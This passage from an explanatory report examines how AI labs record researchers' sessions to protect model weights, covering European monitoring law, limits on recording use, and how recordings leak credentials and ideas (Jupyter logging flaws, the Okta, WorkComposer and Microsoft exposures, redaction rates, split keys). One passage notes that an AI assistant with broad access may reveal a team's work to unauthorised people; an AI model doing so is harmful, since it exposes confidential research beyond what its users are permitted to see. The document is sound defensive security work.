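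The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires employers to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included regular screenshots of employees' computers. Germany is stricter still about keystroke logging. In 2017, its top labour court rejected keylogger evidence against a web developer who had done private work on company time, because his employer had installed the program without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct.

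Many European countries also give staff representatives a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the employees' elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Yet Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023), in *Contested Transparency*, found that European workplaces with employee representation used digital monitoring more than others. Staff may accept a system more readily when they have helped set its limits.

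Meta didn't deploy its tracker in Europe. A lab that records sessions to protect model weights has a stronger justification than one collecting training data, so it could probably record lawfully in both Europe and the United States. It might need narrower settings for staff in London or Munich than for those in San Francisco.

### Limiting how a lab uses recordings

The simplest way to limit recording is to record only sessions that access model weights, and to capture only traffic to the notebook instead of everything on the researcher's laptop. This would keep the researcher's email out of the record. A pause button could do the same, but it would make a security recorder nearly useless. However, an interpretability researcher may work with weights all day, so the people who most need freedom to explore odd ideas would benefit least.

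Barring managers from using recordings in performance reviews should reduce resentment, because attitudes were much worse under monitoring used to judge performance. A promise alone may not convince anyone after the allegations against Meta. The promise would be more credible if managers had no access to the recordings and the written policy listed the few reasons the security team could open them, such as suspected theft.

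Deleting recordings early protects researchers from someone searching years of their work for a pretext to fire them. But investigators would have nothing to replay in a case like Schulte's if the lab had deleted its recordings after 90 days. A reasonable compromise is to delete code, output and video after a few months and keep only the records of logins, file access and transfers for years.

Letting staff see who viewed their recordings would be the most helpful measure for potential whistleblowers, because a manager hunting for the source of a report would leave a trace. European law already provides some of this access. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's top court ruled that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so. A lab could also give names, but immediate notice would warn a real thief, so the lab could delay notice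 until an investigation ends, up to a fixed limit that only someone outside management could extend. The same outsider should have to approve any search that might reveal who made a safety report.

Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, told the trade publication Human Resources Director that employees accept data collection more easily when it is open, combined across many people and never used to punish. A security recorder can meet only the first condition, because it has to identify individuals and its recordings may be used to dismiss them. That makes openness about the rules more important, and it is a reason to doubt that any safeguards will make people forget the recorder.

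### Weighing this against the threat

Labs have good reason to accept some of these effects on researchers. Ding's conviction and xAI's allegations against Li suggest that the insider threat is real. Platformer noted that in April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing technology from US AI labs on an industrial scale. None of this shows how often researchers copy weights, but a lab could not recover a stolen model from a rival or a government.

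The threat of theft justifies some records better than others. Logs of file access and outgoing data bear directly on theft and reveal little about a researcher's ideas. Records of code and output can help explain a suspicious transfer, but they also expose failed experiments and the evidence behind a safety complaint. Keystroke logs and constant video are the most intrusive and add little extra evidence for notebook work. A lab could therefore log file access and outgoing data for everyone, record code and output but open those records only for a specific reason, and use keystroke logging and constant video only when investigating a particular person.

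## How recordings themselves can leak secrets

A session recording is another copy of the research, stored somewhere the researcher doesn't control. A lab that records its staff to protect model weights also has to secure the recordings.

### What a recording picks up

Suppose Alice spends an afternoon on a checkpoint from run 7. She pastes an access token into a cell to download some test sentences, loads the checkpoint, prints part of a layer and draws a chart. Then she writes a note on why she thinks the team's new training method made the loss jump. A gateway recorder that saves code and output would keep all of this.

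| Content | How it gets in | Recorders most likely to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Someone types one at a prompt or in the wrong window | Keystroke recorders, and screen recorders if it appears on screen |
| Access tokens | Someone pastes one into a cell, or an error report prints a web address that contains one | Cell logs, gateway and screen recorders |
| File locations | The code that opens a file names it | Nearly all, including system-call logs |
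| Printed outputs and plots | The notebook displays them below the cell | Gateway and screen recorders |
| Unpublished methods | Researchers write them in code and notes | Cell logs, gateway and screen recorders |
| Pieces of the weights | Someone prints part of a layer | Gateway and screen recorders |

The last row is usually harmless. PyTorch, the software library behind `torch.load`, shortens large layers when it prints them and by default shows only 36 numbers from the corners. But people can change that setting, and notebooks save whatever they display. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a one-line fix came with a much larger change to the notebook file, because the file also stored a very large block of numbers that the code had displayed.

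Many people besides the reviewers may be able to open a recording. They include the administrators of the recorder, its storage and its backups, and the vendor's staff if the vendor hosts the files. If the recorder malfunctions, the lab may send a sample recording to a support engineer at another company.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, covers several of these routes. It examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, and lists less secure copies, vendors and security tools with access to code among the ways such ideas can leak. It also warns that an AI assistant with broad access may reveal one team's work to someone without permission to see it. A language model that searches or summarises recordings could do the same.

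### Comparing a recording with a checkpoint

The table uses the earlier storage estimates and assumes 3 MB an hour for text and 100 MB an hour for video.

| Item | Size | Number that would fit in 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| An access token | 50 bytes | 20 billion |
| A training method in 100 lines of code | 5 KB | 200 million |
| Text recording of a two-hour session | 6 MB | 170,000 |
| Screen recording of a two-hour session | 200 MB | 5,000 |

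A recording could hardly leak a whole model. A 1 TB checkpoint at 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights. At 1,000 weights per screen and one new screen per second, displaying them all would take about 16 years.

Ideas take up much less space than model weights. The example lab's 100,000 text recordings from one year would total 600 GB, less than a single checkpoint, yet they would contain a large part of what the lab learned that year. Measuring egress, the best signal of weight theft, is nearly useless for detecting the theft of ideas, because even RAND's example server, which returns at most 400 KB an hour, could send out 80 training methods of 5 KB each in an hour.

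Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas can leak through a conversation or a screen that somebody else can see, whereas full weights are far too large to leak this way. They cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to collect sensitive information by looking around offices at 46 companies and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy screens, so it had an interest in a high figure, but it is hard to dispute that people can collect sensitive information by looking at screens. Someone with a screen recording can see the same information and can pause the recording to read it.

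One leaked checkpoint would probably do more damage than most leaked ideas, because a stolen model works at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the buyer of an idea may well be a rival lab that has all of these and can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. RAND's report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

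A leaked credential can also expose the model weights. If Alice's token still works and has permission to read checkpoints, a thief who finds the 50-byte token in a recording may be able to download a terabyte of weights.

### Login cookies in Jupyter's error logs

Software can log credentials by accident. After Alice logs in to Jupyter, her browser proves who she is by sending a cookie, a small piece of data, with each request. Jupyter's server logged extra detail about failed requests to help developers find the fault. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-24757 Detail*, an entry in the US catalogue of software flaws, that detail included the cookie whenever the failure was an internal server error.

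People could read these logs without administrator rights, so a colleague on a shared machine could have copied Alice's cookie and used it to access her notebook server, including any checkpoint she had in memory. If the lab also sent its logs to a central system, which is good practice, the cookies would have been copied there too.

Jupyter fixed the flaw in March 2022 with version 1.15.4 of Jupyter Server. The older Jupyter Notebook program had the same flaw, listed as CVE-2022-24758, but sources disagree about which version fixed it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-24758* (2022) describes versions before 6.4.9 as vulnerable, while GCVE's *GHSA-m87f-39q9-6f55* (2022) tells users to upgrade to 6.4.10. An administrator who stopped at 6.4.9 may have wrongly believed the server was safe.

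These entries describe what an attacker could have done and don't report a theft. They are still good evidence that a lab should check its ordinary debugging logs for secrets, as well as the recordings it makes on purpose.

### Browser recordings at Okta

The 2023 breach of Okta, which provides login systems to other companies, shows what a thief can do with recorded credentials. When a customer reports a fault on a website, support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between the customer's browser and the site. Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* explains that such faults are hard to diagnose without the full session. But the file can contain the session token that keeps the customer logged in.

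According to Okta's account in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October, and used tokens from the HAR files to take over the sessions of five of them. The intruder got in through a service account whose password an employee had saved to a personal Google account while using a work laptop. Okta thinks the intruder probably got the password from that Google account.

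Bradbury's first notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), emphasised that the support system was separate from Okta's main login service. That separation didn't protect the five customers, because the recordings in the support system contained working keys to the login service. An AI lab could make the same mistake by guarding its checkpoints closely but using an ordinary file server to store recordings of people opening them.

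Okta had advised customers to remove credentials from HAR files before sending them, according to ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta’s data breach*. This made redaction the responsibility of people who were trying to fix a different problem and may not have known what a session token looked like.

### Storage that anyone could open

In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found over 21 million screenshots from WorkComposer, a program employers use to monitor staff, in online storage that anyone could open, according to Slashdot's *Employee Monitoring App Leaks 21 Million Screenshots In Real Time*. Cluley (2025), in *21 million employee screenshots leaked in bossware breach blunder*, adds that the storage had no password or encryption and exposed usernames and network addresses.

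TechRadar's *Top employee monitoring app leaks 21 million screenshots on thousands of users* reports that WorkComposer claimed more than 200,000 active users, which works out to roughly 100 leaked screenshots each. Cybernews wrote that the images could contain emails, internal chats and login details. This is very likely with so many pictures of people at work, though the statement doesn't include a count of exposed passwords. The users' employers couldn't have prevented the leak by securing their own computers, because WorkComposer had the images.

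A mistake by Microsoft's AI researchers exposed far more data. In July 2020, they published a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for downloading image-recognition models. The link was supposed to open one set of files but opened the whole storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal chat messages.

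These were workstation backups, not session recordings, but they held much of what recordings would have captured. Both employees had left Microsoft by the time it described the leak. The link also let visitors delete and overwrite files, so an intruder could have destroyed evidence if an investigation had relied on that storage.

Wiz, a security company, found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) reported that the leak exposed no customer data. It also acknowledged that its own scanner had already found the link, but the system had wrongly marked it as a false positive. A lab with an alarm for exposed recordings could miss a real leak in the same way.

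### Attacks on the makers of access tools

PAM vendors are attractive targets because one vendor's tools can give access to machines at many organisations. In December 2024, the PAM vendor BeyondTrust discovered that attackers had obtained a key to its cloud-based remote support service. The key let them reset passwords on customers' systems, according to TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*. BeyondTrust cancelled the key and suspended the systems it knew the attackers had reached.

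WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025) reports that the attack affected 17 customers. These included several US Treasury offices, where the attackers obtained unclassified data. Cybersecurity Dive describes the attackers as state-linked. BeyondTrust had been one of the first companies to warn Okta of suspicious activity a year earlier, so even a capable security company can fail to notice that one of its own keys has been stolen.

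In June 2025, Teleport fixed a critical flaw that could let someone bypass its SSH login checks. In February 2026, BeyondTrust fixed a critical flaw in its own software that let attackers run commands, without logging in, on its remote-support servers and some older privileged-access servers. Attackers began to exploit it within days.

The Treasury attack involved remote access, and the reports don't mention stolen recordings. But anyone who controls a lab's recording gateway can both watch researchers live and replay their old sessions. A lab can reduce both risks by running the gateway itself, installing fixes quickly and storing finished recordings where the gateway can't read them.

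### Keeping credentials out

The simplest defence is not to record passwords. Most programs that ask for a password stop the terminal from displaying it, so a recorder that saves only the display, such as tlog with its default settings, doesn't capture it. By contrast, sudo saves passwords by default when it records typed input. If an administrator turns this off, sudo looks for words such as "Password:" in the output and stores asterisks in place of what the user types next. This masking fails if sudo doesn't recognise a program's password prompt.

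Jupyter marks password requests in its messages, which makes it easier to keep passwords out of recordings. A gateway recorder could drop the reply to any marked request. But it would still save a token that a researcher pasted into a cell, because cell contents are sent as ordinary code. Labs can reduce this problem by having the notebook server supply credentials, so researchers don't need to paste them.

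Redaction software searches for secrets that still end up in a recording. Some companies start all their access tokens with the same few characters, which makes those tokens easy to find. To find other secrets, the software looks for long strings that seem random. AI research produces many harmless strings of this kind, such as the hashes people use to check whether a checkpoint copied correctly.

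In 2023, Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues tested nine tools that search source code for secrets. Gitleaks found the most but still missed 12 percent, and the next two missed 33 and 48 percent. Only 46 percent of the strings Gitleaks flagged were real secrets. If 1,000 of the example lab's recordings each contained one credential, redacting everything Gitleaks flagged would, at those rates, leave 120 credentials in place and hide about 1,000 harmless strings. The test didn't cover notebooks or recordings, so the rates there could be quite different.

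Video is harder, because the software has to read the text in every frame. If a token stays on screen for 30 frames and the software has a 95 percent chance of finding it in each, the chance that it finds all 30 is:

```
0.95^30 ≈ 0.21
```

If the software's misses are independent from frame to frame, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one frame still shows the token. In practice, the software would often miss the same token in frame after frame, which raises the chance of a clean recording above 21 percent but also leaves some tokens visible throughout. Hiding the same part of the screen for a few seconds before and after each detection would help.

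Redaction does almost nothing to protect research ideas. Redaction tools can find access tokens by their format, but no pattern distinguishes an unpublished training method from other code.

Some credentials will always end up in recordings, so they should stop working quickly. After its breach, Okta began offering a setting that makes administrators log in again if their network changes, so a token copied from a recording is much less useful on another network. By contrast, the owners of the Microsoft link had extended it in 2021 to work until 2051.

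### Splitting the key between two people

Encryption protects a stolen recording only if the thief doesn't also get the key. A lab can split the key so that nobody can open a recording alone. Suppose the key is 7342, though real keys are far longer. The software picks a random number, say 5816, and gives it to one person. It gives a second person 1526, which is the key minus that number. (If the result is negative, the software adds 10,000.) Either number alone is random and fits every possible key, but together they add up to 7342.

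If either person loses their share, the lab can never open its recordings. Adi Shamir published a solution in 1979 that lets any two of three people recover the key. In a toy version, the key is the height at which a straight line starts. If the key is 7 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step, the three people get the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points are enough to work out the line and its starting height. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through it.

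RAND's insights report includes multiparty threshold cryptography, the broader family this method belongs to, in its third security level. It lists the measure under software integrity, so applying it to recordings goes beyond what the report describes. The report also treats dividing information between separate groups as the main principle for protecting ideas. Each project's recordings should have their own key, because keeping them all in one archive with one key would undo that separation.

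The recorder can encrypt each recording with a public key, which can't decrypt it, so the recorder needs neither share. Had WorkComposer's customers held the only decryption keys, the exposed screenshots would have been unreadable. But the two shares have to be combined on some machine, and an intruder there could copy the complete key. Two colleagues who approve requests all day may also stop checking the reasons.

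Automated review is harder to reconcile with requiring two people to approve access, because a language model that reads every recording needs the key all the time. An attacker who takes over the review system gets the same access without anyone's approval. The lab could instead have the model review each session as it ends and then seal the recording, but this would make it harder to search old sessions for something the lab learned about later, as Anthropic did when it searched its 481 million transcripts.

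RAND's third level also restricts or blocks screenshots on computers used for sensitive research. A lab at this level that records screens would be continuously capturing the same material it stops researchers from capturing in screenshots. The recording could still be allowed, because RAND permits exceptions that are explicitly authorised and monitored, but a central video archive would be a very large exception.

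### Deleting old recordings and logging replays

A leak can expose only the recordings the lab still has. If the example lab records 200,000 hours a year and deletes everything after 90 days, a thief who copies the archive gets about 49,000 hours. If it keeps two years of recordings, the thief gets 400,000. Early deletion works best for ideas that stay valuable for only a few weeks before rivals find them too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that other ideas stay valuable for years, and a thief might already have those by the time the lab deletes the recording.

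The lab also has to delete every copy of a recording. An investigator may have exported a clip to a laptop, and last month's backup may contain the files that the lab deleted today. As the Microsoft leak showed, people forget about backups. If the lab encrypts each recording with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable except any that someone exported unencrypted.

A lab should also log every replay, but Okta logged access to its support files and at first still missed the thefts. When someone opened a file through a support case, the system logged one type of event. The intruder went directly to the list of files, which produced a different type. Okta's investigators searched only for events linked to cases, and for 14 days they found no suspicious downloads. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust gave them a network address that the intruder had used. Even then,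 they initially missed the intruder's final hours because some logs arrived late.

Before relying on replay logs, a lab should open a test recording in every way the software allows, including viewing, downloading, exporting and restoring from a backup, and check that a single log search finds every access. Shared links need a separate check because Wiz found that creating a link like Microsoft's left no record in the cloud service, and that administrators had to switch on logging of its use for each storage account.

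Someone also has to read the replay log. If a reviewer had 12 sessions to check in a week and opened 40, a supervisor should ask about the other 28. This comparison requires no knowledge of the research, and a small script could do it every night.

### What redaction takes from an investigation

Anything that the software removes permanently is also missing when investigators need it. Suppose a researcher's cell sends a file to an outside storage account through a link like Microsoft's. The link contains an address, a list of permissions, an expiry date and a secret signature. A recorder could save it in any of these forms:

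```
original      store.example/box?access=write&expires=2051&sig=k3Zx9Qp...
all hidden    HIDDEN
part hidden   store.example/box?access=write&expires=2051&sig=secret-7c2e
```

If a recording shows the full link used to transfer a file, anyone who reads the recording can use that link. Hiding the whole link removes that danger, but an investigator can no longer tell where the file went. Hiding only the part that grants access keeps the destination visible.

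The label `7c2e` is a fingerprint that the software calculates from the secret using its own key. The same secret always gets the same label, so an investigator who finds a stolen token can calculate its label and search for every session that used it. Without the key, someone who had the recordings could uncover weak passwords by calculating labels for millions of common ones and looking for matches.

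Labelling a redaction doesn't help if nobody knows what the removed text was. A long run of random-looking characters might be a credential, a file's fingerprint or a piece of model data, and nobody can find out which once the software has deleted it. The recorder should at least save the length of whatever it removes, so that a reviewer can tell a 40-character gap, which could easily be a token, from a 4 MB gap, which is too long to be one. The recorder should also redact before it seals the log against alteration, because a later change would look like tampering.

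A lab can protect secrets and still keep evidence by making two copies of each recording. Reviewers see a redacted copy, and the original stays encrypted under a split key until its deletion date. Because the original could still leak, the lab should revoke any credential that the redaction software finds in it. Okta revoked the session tokens in the stolen files on the same days it identified them. Once a token is revoked, an investigator can still see in the recording that someone used it, but a thief can't log in with it.

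If the recording of Alice's note about run 7 leaks, it exposes her team's training method, and the lab can't make it secret again. Removing the method from the recording beforehand would also remove her explanation of why she opened the checkpoint. The lab therefore has to keep that part of the record, let only a few people read it, and delete the recording once it is unlikely to be needed.
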